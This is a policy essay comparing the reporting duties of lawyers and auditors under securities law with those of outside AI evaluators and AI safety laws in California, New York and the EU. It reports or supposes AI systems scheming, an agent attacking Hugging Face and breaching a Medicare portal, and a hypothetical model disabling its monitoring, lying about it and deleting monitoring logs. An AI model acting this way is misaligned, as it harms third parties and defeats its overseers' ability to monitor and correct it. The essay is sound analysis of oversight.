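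If warnings did not rise, lawyers might still think punishment unlikely, which a survey could check. Or they might fear punishment but fail to recognise violations, as Langevoort's theory predicts. To test the second explanation, researchers could give lawyers the papers from a real case with the names removed, tell half of them that they represented the company and the other half that they were independent reviewers, and ask each whether the evidence required a report. If those told they represented the company were much less likely to say it did, harsher penalties alone would be unlikely to solve the problem.

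## Whether a duty to report needs a duty to look

Part 205 and section 10A both depend on what a professional "becomes aware" of. A lawyer who never sees the distributors' letters has nothing to report, and Part 205 does not require her to look for them. Section 10A does require auditors to search, but only for certain illegal acts. The road-safety law had a similar gap at General Motors, where nobody formally determined that there was a defect to report.

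### Why an auditor may prefer not to know

Suppose an audit firm could check whether a chemical company disposes of its waste legally, although no rule requires it to. The check would cost the firm $50,000, which it could not bill, and would have a 10 per cent chance of uncovering illegal dumping. If the firm found dumping, it would have to tell the audit committee, and it estimates that doing so would cost $1 million, mainly because it might lose the client. The expected cost of checking is therefore $50,000 plus 10 per cent of $1 million, or $150,000. Not checking would break no rule and would leave the firm with nothing to report.

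A heavier penalty for failing to report would not change this, because a firm that knows nothing has nothing to report, but a penalty for failing to check would. The firm does better to check only if *qL* is greater than *k* + *vC*, where *k* is the cost of the check, *v* the chance of finding a violation, *C* the cost of reporting it, *L* the penalty for not checking and *q* the chance that a regulator imposes that penalty. With a $3 million penalty, the chance of punishment must exceed 5 per cent, or 15 per cent for a client with a 40 per cent chance of a violation. The firm therefore has the strongest incentive not to check its riskiest clients, where a check would be most useful.

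Real auditors have other reasons to look, since an unrecorded fine can make the accounts wrong and investors may then sue. But the PCAOB's (2023) review of research on auditors' incentives found more reasons to hold back than to investigate further. Auditors work to tight budgets and dread unpleasant conversations with managers, and supervisors sometimes penalise them when justified scepticism turns up no error.

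### What AS 2405 leaves out

Section 10A requires every audit of an issuer to include procedures designed to detect illegal acts that have a direct and material effect on the accounts. The PCAOB's auditing standard on illegal acts, AS 2405, has the same limit. Breaches of tax or pension law have a direct effect, because those laws help determine the amounts a company records. Breaches of environmental or workplace-safety law usually affect the accounts only indirectly, when the company must record a fine or disclose that it may have to pay one.

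Auditors must stay alert to indirect violations, ask managers about them and obtain managers' written assurances. But under AS 2405, an audit does not normally include procedures designed to find such violations. Managers hiding illegal dumping are unlikely to admit it when an auditor asks. Once an auditor comes across a possible violation, however, the auditor must evaluate it, whether its effect on the financial statements is direct or indirect.

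The AICPA issued the standard in 1988, before section 10A was enacted, and the PCAOB adopted it in April 2003 as an interim measure. Even the search it does require can fail. PCAOB inspectors found that some auditors had not recognised company loans to officers as illegal, although the companies had disclosed the loans in documents the auditors were checking.

### The proposal of June 2023

On 6 June 2023 the PCAOB proposed to replace AS 2405 and drop the distinction between direct and indirect effects. The proposal became known as NOCLAR, for noncompliance with laws and regulations, the term that would have replaced "illegal acts". In every audit, the auditor would have had to:

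- identify the laws that the company could break with a reasonably possible material effect on its accounts;
- assess the risk that such a breach had made the accounts materially wrong, and plan the audit to address that risk;
- look for information that the company had broken, or might have broken, one of those laws.

Asking managers would not have been enough on its own. At a chemical company, the auditor would probably have identified the rules on waste, studied how managers made sure staff followed them, and read reports by the company's specialists and by environmental regulators. At a company operating where bribery was common, the auditor might have tested payments for signs of bribes. Tarrant Water's auditor would then have searched for invoices like the consultant's.

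| | AS 2405 | 2023 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Planned search | Illegal acts with a direct and material effect on the accounts | Breaches of any law where a breach could reasonably have a material effect |
| Work on indirect violations | Questions to managers and their written assurances | Planned procedures, such as testing controls or reading regulators' reports |
| Telling the audit committee | The auditor makes sure that the committee knows, but managers may deliver the news | The auditor tells the committee of the suspicion, and later of its conclusion |
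| Telling the SEC | Section 10A applies | Section 10A applies |

The proposal would have required auditors to search more widely for illegal acts without adding a new duty to report to the regulator. But section 10A already covers any illegal act that an auditor learns of, so a wider search would probably have produced more warnings to boards and perhaps more reports to the SEC.

Some audit firms already did more than AS 2405 required, such as reading a client's correspondence with its regulators. But PCAOB staff found that firms generally had no specific procedures for finding indirect violations, and that all of them would have had to revise their methods significantly.

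### The investors' case

Investors had asked for this in 2017, when a working group of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group called AS 2405 outdated and recommended that auditors search for any violation that could have a material effect. Such violations can be expensive, and settlements under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act alone came to $4.2 billion in 2020.

Supporters also argued that auditors were catching too little fraud. PCAOB board member Thompson, in *Statement on Proposed Amendments to PCAOB Auditing Standards*, cited a survey in which auditors detected only 4 per cent of cases of occupational fraud, and called this "simply unacceptable". That survey covered private and public companies worldwide, so it is a poor measure of American audits. The Consumer Federation of America cited a later study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which estimated that only a third of corporate frauds normally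 come to light and that fraud destroyed $830 billion of shareholders' wealth in 2021. But that total includes false accounting, which auditors must already look for, so it does not show how much a wider search would save.

The PCAOB's own evidence makes the case for searching for indirect violations look more modest. One study it cited found that when companies misreport their finances, damage to their reputation costs shareholders more than 7.5 times as much as all official penalties. After environmental violations and bribery, researchers found little or no such damage, and share prices fell mainly because of the penalties. Yet the proposal would have expanded the search most for these violations. Early detection could still have saved investors large fines, and the public would have gained from cleaner water or fewer bribes.

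### The objections and the two dissents

Two of the five board members, Duane DesParte and Christina Ho, voted against issuing the proposal. They were the board's two accountants (Gibson Dunn, *Another Step in Seeking to Broaden the Scope of Public Company Audits*, 2023). In a dissent published by the PCAOB, DesParte objected that auditors would have to check compliance across a company's entire operations. He considered this well beyond their core competency and expected many if not all audits to need lawyers and other specialists "at great cost".

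The PCAOB answered that auditors would examine only laws that mattered to the accounts, and would not have to judge matters outside their expertise. The main requirement in its draft had that limit, but one of the stated objectives was to identify noncompliance in general, and a question to the public described a search "without regard to the effect" on the accounts. The auditor of a multinational would also have had to survey many laws to learn which ones mattered. Christina Ho, whose dissent the PCAOB published, asked commenters whether auditors could draw up a complete list without significantly raising their fees.

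Nobody produced a good estimate of the cost. The PCAOB expected it to be substantial but gave no figure, an omission that a critique commissioned by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce emphasized. In its own letter, the Chamber (2023) calculated that tripling audit fees would add more than $36 billion a year. It noted that fees had more than doubled between 2002 and 2004, when companies first had to have their internal financial controls audited, but that does not show they would triple this time.

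If tripling the fees would have added $36 billion, companies were paying about $18 billion, and a 10 per cent increase would have cost them about $1.8 billion. Fraud losses were estimated at $830 billion a year. The proposal would have had to prevent about 0.2 per cent of those losses to recover $1.8 billion, and more than 4 per cent to recover $36 billion. The disagreement over costs therefore depended largely on how much fees would rise, which neither side had measured.

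Liability was another worry. The PCAOB accepted that investors might sue auditors more often over missed violations, but it welcomed the extra incentive to look. In the formula above, lawsuits would raise the cost of not checking. They might also lead auditors to hire lawyers they did not need, although competition over fees would discourage this.

The PCAOB also recognised that companies might tell auditors less about their internal investigations. Misleading an auditor is illegal, but an auditor may not notice that managers have become a little less forthcoming. The bar makes a similar argument about candour with lawyers, but it is weaker for auditors because a listed company must be audited, whereas a manager can avoid consulting a lawyer.

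The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents audit firms, supported modernising auditing standards in its comment letter (CAQ, 2023) and did not defend AS 2405 as it stood. But according to CAQ's *Statement on the PCAOB's NOCLAR Roundtable Event* (2024), the PCAOB's public roundtable in March 2024 failed to address concerns raised in 78 per cent of the comment letters.

### From November 2024 to late 2026

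On 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election, the PCAOB's agenda still listed NOCLAR for action by the end of the year (CPA Practice Advisor, *Here's What's On the Updated PCAOB Standard-Setting, Rulemaking Agendas*, 2024). On 12 November its staff instead published a guide to auditors' existing duties, and six days later a spokesperson said the board would take no further action on NOCLAR that year. *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* (Ho, 2024) reported doubts that the SEC could approve the standard so close to a change of administration. Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant, called the decision a "total capitulation" to the large audit firms.

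The project then seemed dead. On 5 May 2026 the PCAOB's new leaders dropped nearly all the earlier projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). The activities listed in Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) did not include NOCLAR. But the PCAOB (2026) described that list as interim until its staff had analysed public comments on its priorities.

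On 23 June the board asked the public whether it should take up NOCLAR again. It would reconsider the comments on the 2023 proposal and weigh any changes alongside the fraud standard, according to Soyoung Ho (2026), in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*. The project was back on the agenda by 1 October, along with work on fraud, auditor independence and two other subjects (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB updates agendas to reflect board priorities and stakeholder input*).

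In November 2026 the PCAOB's staff were still evaluating comments on the proposal and drawing up a project plan, according to the board's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. They had set a date for a proposal on auditor independence but not for a new proposal on AS 2405, so that standard remains in force with its old limit.

A new proposal will probably demand less than the last one. The staff are considering bringing AS 2405 into line with section 10A, which requires auditors to search only for illegal acts with direct effects. They are also looking at the international auditing standard ISA 250, which similarly distinguishes laws with direct effects from those with indirect effects. For the indirect ones, it mainly requires auditors to question managers and read letters from regulators. Steven Laughton, a new board member, has used NOCLAR as an example of why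 he prefers smaller changes, which he calls "singles and doubles", according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting*.

### The international ethics code and the European Union

Outside the United States, rule-makers have widened the duty to report more than the duty to look. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes a code that many national professional bodies adopt, and since July 2017 the code has included provisions on non-compliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR). An auditor who comes across or suspects a violation must raise it with managers and, where appropriate, the board, and urge them to correct it. If their response is inadequate, the auditor must decide whether the public interest requires further action.

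Further action can include telling a public authority, even if no law requires it. The code does not treat this as a breach of confidentiality, but national laws that forbid disclosure take precedence. In 2012 the ethics board proposed making disclosure compulsory in some cases, but after strong objections it decided only to permit it. The code is broader than section 10A because the auditor may act without first finding a material effect on the accounts, but it is weaker because the auditor may decide not to disclose.

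The European Union's 2014 audit regulation, most of which has applied since June 2016, compels disclosure by auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. Under Article 7, an auditor who suspects irregularities, or has reasonable grounds to, must tell the company and invite it to investigate. If the company does not investigate, the auditor must inform the member state's designated authority. Article 12 also requires auditors to report certain serious matters promptly to the supervisor, such as doubt about whether the company can keep operating or the auditor's refusal to give an opinion on its accounts.

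| | Section 10A | International ethics code | EU audit regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | Information that an illegal act may have occurred | A violation, or a suspected one, that the auditor comes across | Suspicion of irregularities, or reasonable grounds for it |
| When an authority hears | The company leaves a material illegal act uncorrected, and this could justify resignation or a non-standard opinion | The auditor judges that the public interest calls for it, and the law allows it | The company does not investigate, or one of the serious matters arises |
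| Is disclosure compulsory? | Yes | No, unless other law requires it | Yes |

A European auditor can therefore be required to report to an authority much earlier than an American one. But as worded, Article 7 lets a company keep a suspicion from the authorities by starting an investigation, even a poor one.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed four years after the European rules took effect. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 two banks in the Philippines said that documents showing they held €1.9 billion of Wirecard's money were false. EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts, and the company filed for insolvency a week later.

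The Financial Times had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and it later reported that a whistleblower inside EY had warned in 2016 of possible fraud. It also reported that for several years EY had not asked a bank in Singapore directly whether it held the large sums Wirecard claimed to have there, relying instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud designed to deceive it. Forged documents can fool a careful auditor, but asking the bank directly is a standard way to guard against them.

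The European duty to report was of little use while EY accepted the documents it received. Even a firm suspicion might not have led to a report under Article 7, because Wirecard commissioned investigations, including one by KPMG in 2019. The authorities might not have welcomed a report either. In early 2019 Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting on a fall in Wirecard's shares, and it filed a criminal complaint against Financial Times journalists.

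Wirecard is weak evidence for the wider search that the PCAOB proposed, because auditors already had to verify cash in the bank. It is better evidence for inspecting auditors' work while a company is still trading. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients, but only in 2023, almost three years after Wirecard's investors had lost their money.

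## What outside evaluators of AI systems may and must report now

Auditors must report illegal acts that they find, but they need not look for many kinds of illegal act. By contrast, developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, give outside evaluators access to their models to look for dangerous behaviour, but the main AI safety laws in California, New York and the European Union put the duty to report it on developers, not evaluators. What an evaluator may say depends mostly on its agreement with the developer.

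### Who tests the models

METR, an American nonprofit, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people meant to control it. Its *Scheming research* describes the group's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, evaluates models and investigates incidents.

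The British and American governments have their own testing institutes, which work with developers by agreement and do not regulate them. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo and both government institutes among its outside testers. When a government institute finds something dangerous, part of the government knows at once, but a private evaluator's finding reaches the government only if someone publishes it or passes it on.

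Evaluators have also had limited access to models. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release. In that year's best-known incident, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo believes that testing the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

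After that attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside their companies. They also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Each developer has settled the details of these promises with its evaluators by contract.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced "employee-like access" for a six-person METR team. The team has company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic compared the team to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But METR is a private organisation, whereas bank examiners work for the regulator, which therefore learns what they learn.

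METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists customer data, details of model architecture and material covered by attorney-client privilege as examples. Anthropic decides what falls within the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

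The privilege category could matter more than it seems. If a worrying result leads staff to ask the company's lawyers for advice, that correspondence is probably privileged, and METR could not publish it even if it showed how the company responded.

METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

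The outcome was different in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's right to remove material in this case covered "any non-public information", much broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

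METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion under these terms, but outsiders then have to take much of the reasoning on trust, as investors do with an audit opinion.

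METR had been developing this practice in earlier reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, commented on each of five redactions by Anthropic. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR noted where any information they withheld had mattered to its conclusions.

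The evaluator's own rules also restrict its staff. METR (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by a codename. This protects the access METR depends on, but a researcher who finds something alarming may have few colleagues to consult.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models) as assessors. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms differ by assessor.

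| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models |
| What the developer can keep unpublished | Information in predefined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
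| What the evaluator can say anyway | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified | How redactions limit its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement that looks much like a lawyer's duty to report up. Transluce takes a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly if those steps are not enough. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings whether or not there is a dispute. In one respect this is stronger than Part 205, because no one has to decide first that the evidence is serious enough for the directors to see.

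But under this arrangement, too, some findings can go no further than the board. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and it cannot publish results about such models. If it caught one deceiving the people who monitor it, the committee would learn of this, but Transluce could not mention it in the public report. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, so it has no fee to lose, but it hopes for broader access in 2027, which OpenAI will decide whether to grant.

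Apollo faces a different difficulty. It may not publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

An employee who wants to warn Apollo cannot easily do so in private either. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

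Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits an essential part of the agreement, and Apollo soon used that right. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models would act against users or whether safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

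Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

### Who must report under the AI laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes its approach as trusting developers to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check what they say. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside evaluators, and when they release a new model, they must say how far such evaluators were involved. The act does not require the evaluators themselves to report anything to the state.

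The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition covers:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury;
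- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt, but it excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Suppose Okafor works for an evaluator inside Halden, an invented developer. She builds a test in which a model could gain by switching off its monitoring software. The model does so and then lies about it. Halden has no incident to report, because her test was meant to provoke that behaviour. If she had found the same conduct in the records of Halden's ordinary work, and it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, Halden would have had to report it to the state within 15 days of discovery.

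The exception is sensible, since without it developers would have to report every successful test and might run fewer of them. But much of evaluators' work is provoking bad behaviour under controlled conditions, so the law doesn't cover many of their most useful warnings, no matter who would have to report them.

Okafor could choose to report an incident herself, because California must provide a reporting channel for the public as well as developers. But her agreement with Halden might forbid it, and SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only a developer's own employees who work on these risks. A federal law protects individuals from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret to officials in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. That protection does not apply if the model's behaviour is frightening but legal.

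New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and said developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Ziosi notes that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a model that poses systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports, ranging from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

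| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Safety incident, defined much as in California | Serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Without undue delay; under the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
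| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | The state | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Due in force on 1 January 2027 | Duty in force since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |

The European code comes closest to giving evaluators a place in the reporting system. Signatories must generally have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. They must also include any available reports by those evaluators in their submissions to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality agreements. An evaluator's finding can therefore reach a regulator even if no incident has happened, but the developer sends it.

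### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using other software, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay was at least 63 days (30 June to 1 September). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

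That is more than four times California's 15-day deadline, but SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because an intrusion with minor effects does not involve death, injury or catastrophe. It would count only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The European code's 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, but the code provides for reports to European authorities, not to Australia.

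The American deadlines also start only when the developer discovers an incident or determines that one occurred. If a company takes eight weeks to notice what its agent did, it can report 15 days after noticing and still comply with California's rule. The five-day duty at General Motors had the same weakness.

A duty to report would not have brought the news sooner from an evaluator who saw only finished models before release and so had nothing to report. An evaluator who was reading the records of OpenAI's agents in June might have found the breach before the company did, or at least asked why nobody had told the Australians. OpenAI's embedded assessments began only after the breach had become public.

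Several proposals could change who has to report. Australia has a proposed law on AI standards, section 164 of a Massachusetts Senate bill concerns AI, and a Californian bill called the Assure Act was reported in December 2026. None is yet in force. Whether any of them would bind evaluators depends on who it requires to report. A law that makes a developer hire an outside auditor, or publish that auditor's report, leaves the developer as the only party accountable to the state. Section 10A, by contrast, can oblige the auditor itself to report.

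Anthropic aims to have a plan by 15 December for how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### What the securities duties reach at a developer

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk…* (2026). A pending registration makes a company an issuer, so Part 205 already covers lawyers who advise Anthropic on its filings, though it would not ordinarily cover a lawyer who only negotiates the company's contracts with evaluators.

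The auditor's duty is a little less certain during a first share offering, because Section 10A refers to audits that the Securities Exchange Act requires, while a different law, the Securities Act, governs the accounts in that offering. The duty clearly applies by the first annual audit after the company goes public. METR's staff are neither the company's lawyers nor its auditors, so neither rule binds them.

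Dangerous behaviour by a model is not in itself a violation of securities law. Suppose that Halden has also filed to go public, and Brandt, one of its lawyers, is checking the prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors. She reads Okafor's finding that a model switched off its monitoring during ordinary work. If the prospectus accurately describes what happened, she has nothing to report under Part 205.

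The prospectus might warn that Halden's models "could" one day evade its controls. Courts have treated such warnings as misleading when the event has already happened. In 2018 Google found that a fault in its social network had exposed users' private data for three years. Its legal and policy staff warned executives that disclosure would bring regulatory scrutiny, and its parent, Alphabet, stated in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue over those reports in *In re Alphabet* (2021).

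If the finding is material, Brandt probably has to report it up the chain. But Halden's chief legal officer can end the matter by rewriting the sentence. Investors would then know about the model's behaviour, and Halden could keep using the model as before.

Even this duty would be weaker if experts disagreed. If Okafor thought it plausible that a model had crossed Halden's warning threshold and the company's scientists honestly disagreed, careful lawyers could reasonably differ about whether a prospectus that denied the crossing was false, and evidence on which they could reasonably differ does not trigger Part 205.

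A breach of fiduciary duty might also trigger a lawyer's duty to report. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in its business. By analogy, a lawyer who saw that an AI developer's board had no way to learn of dangerous models might have to report that under Part 205. The argument is weaker for AI because food makers must obey detailed safety laws and AI developers have far fewer. This kind of claim also concerns boards that make no good-faith effort to oversee a risk, so it would rarely succeed where the directors heard the warning and decided to go ahead.

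Section 10A applies only to illegal acts. It isn't illegal for a model to lie to its engineers, so Halden's auditor has nothing to investigate under that section if one does. But SB 53 has made it illegal for Halden to fail to report a critical safety incident in time, or to make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An auditor who learns of either violation would ordinarily have to make sure the audit committee is informed.

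The SEC would still be unlikely to hear of it from the auditor, who under AS 2405 would not normally search for such a violation. The auditor might also consider the fine too small to be material. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and auditors often start by treating about 5 per cent of pre-tax profit as material. If Halden earns $2 billion a year before tax, it would take 100 violations at the maximum fine to reach that threshold of $100 million. The auditor would also have to consider lost customers, lawsuits and whether someone had concealed the incident from investors, any of which could make a small fine matter more.

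A breach like the one at Medicare could come closer to the threshold. An auditor who heard of it would have to consider whether the company had broken a computer-crime or privacy law, which may depend on whether the company intended what its agent did. Large claims for damages could then have a material effect on the accounts. Once a developer is publicly traded, it must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. That rule covers the developer's own information systems, so it would apply more readily to a model that copied itself out of the company than to one that broke into a government portal.

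Okafor could go to the SEC herself. An SEC rule forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual, including an outside evaluator, from telling the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. But she would have to show how Halden might have misled its investors, and the model's behaviour alone would not be enough.

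## Whether a reporting duty could bind AI evaluators

Suppose Okafor is reading the records of Halden's ordinary work, rather than running a test, and sees that a model has deleted entries from the log used to monitor it. Halden's engineers look at the same records and say the model was only keeping the log short. Halden must report any incident it discovers to the state, but it doesn't believe this was one. Okafor disagrees, but no law requires her to tell anyone.

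The law could require Okafor to report the matter to Halden's board and then to the government. It could instead leave the duty with Halden and protect Okafor if she chose to speak out. Or it could rely on her contract and the findings she publishes. Each approach has supporters, but they haven't worked out all the details.

### Obliging the evaluator to report

The case for binding evaluators rests on disagreements like this one. A developer has strong commercial reasons to misread the evidence, and if it honestly does so, it will not report it, however heavy the penalty. Cramton and colleagues' argument for binding lawyers also applies to evaluators. An evaluator could say that she had no choice but to report, and Halden would gain nothing by looking for a more compliant one.

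*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites Boeing as a warning about companies that check themselves. Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the parts of its 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator, but in internal surveys 39 per cent of them perceived undue pressure from managers and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. This is good evidence for outside checks but weaker evidence for a reporting duty, because these employees already had a formal responsibility to the regulator and still felt the pressure.

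Two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, came closest to binding evaluators in a June 2026 discussion draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would have to report its audits to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing institute. The government would therefore receive a finding even if the developer disputed it.

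But the audits would take place only twice a year, and the verifier could refer violations to the attorney general but would not have to. In July Obernolte introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which also provides for independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, including one that required outside audits, but that none had reached the House floor.

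Nobody seems to have proposed a full equivalent of section 10A, under which an evaluator would have to take an urgent finding to the board and, if the board failed to act, to the government. That version is inferred here from the securities rules.

### Obliging only the developer

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers do the reporting, because they have most of the relevant information. The proposal is broader than SB 53. It covers near misses and dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, even if nobody has been harmed. Developers would report all of this to government, along with details of how they train their models. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the information about risks and safeguards, and a developer would have to contribute reports to receive any.

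This approach makes one company clearly responsible. The argument from candour is also stronger here than it is for lawyers or auditors. A listed company must be audited, but few laws require a developer to let an evaluator read its internal records. If everything Okafor read might go to the government, Halden could show her less or end the arrangement. Its engineers might also stop telling her about problems they didn't yet understand.

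But the approach does not resolve a dispute, so its supporters might add a rule that lets evaluators tell the government and protects them from lawsuits and retaliation if they do. That combination is also an inference, modelled on Part 205. Obernolte and Trahan's draft contains part of it, since it would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal AI law. It would not clearly protect someone who reported a dangerous but legal model.

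California at first moved in the opposite direction. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes a 2025 version of a bill that would have let AI auditors disclose a company's confidential information only in listed cases, such as with the company's consent or in response to a subpoena or an official inquiry. Auditors could therefore have answered the state's questions but could not have disclosed confidential information on their own initiative to warn of a problem. The official summary of the act signed in September 2026, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), does not mention this restriction.

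Lifting a ban on reporting does not ensure that evaluators will report. An evaluator who is allowed but not required to report has the same reasons to hesitate as a lawyer whom Part 205 permits to report to the SEC, because the developer will see any report as the evaluator's choice.

### Relying on contracts and publication

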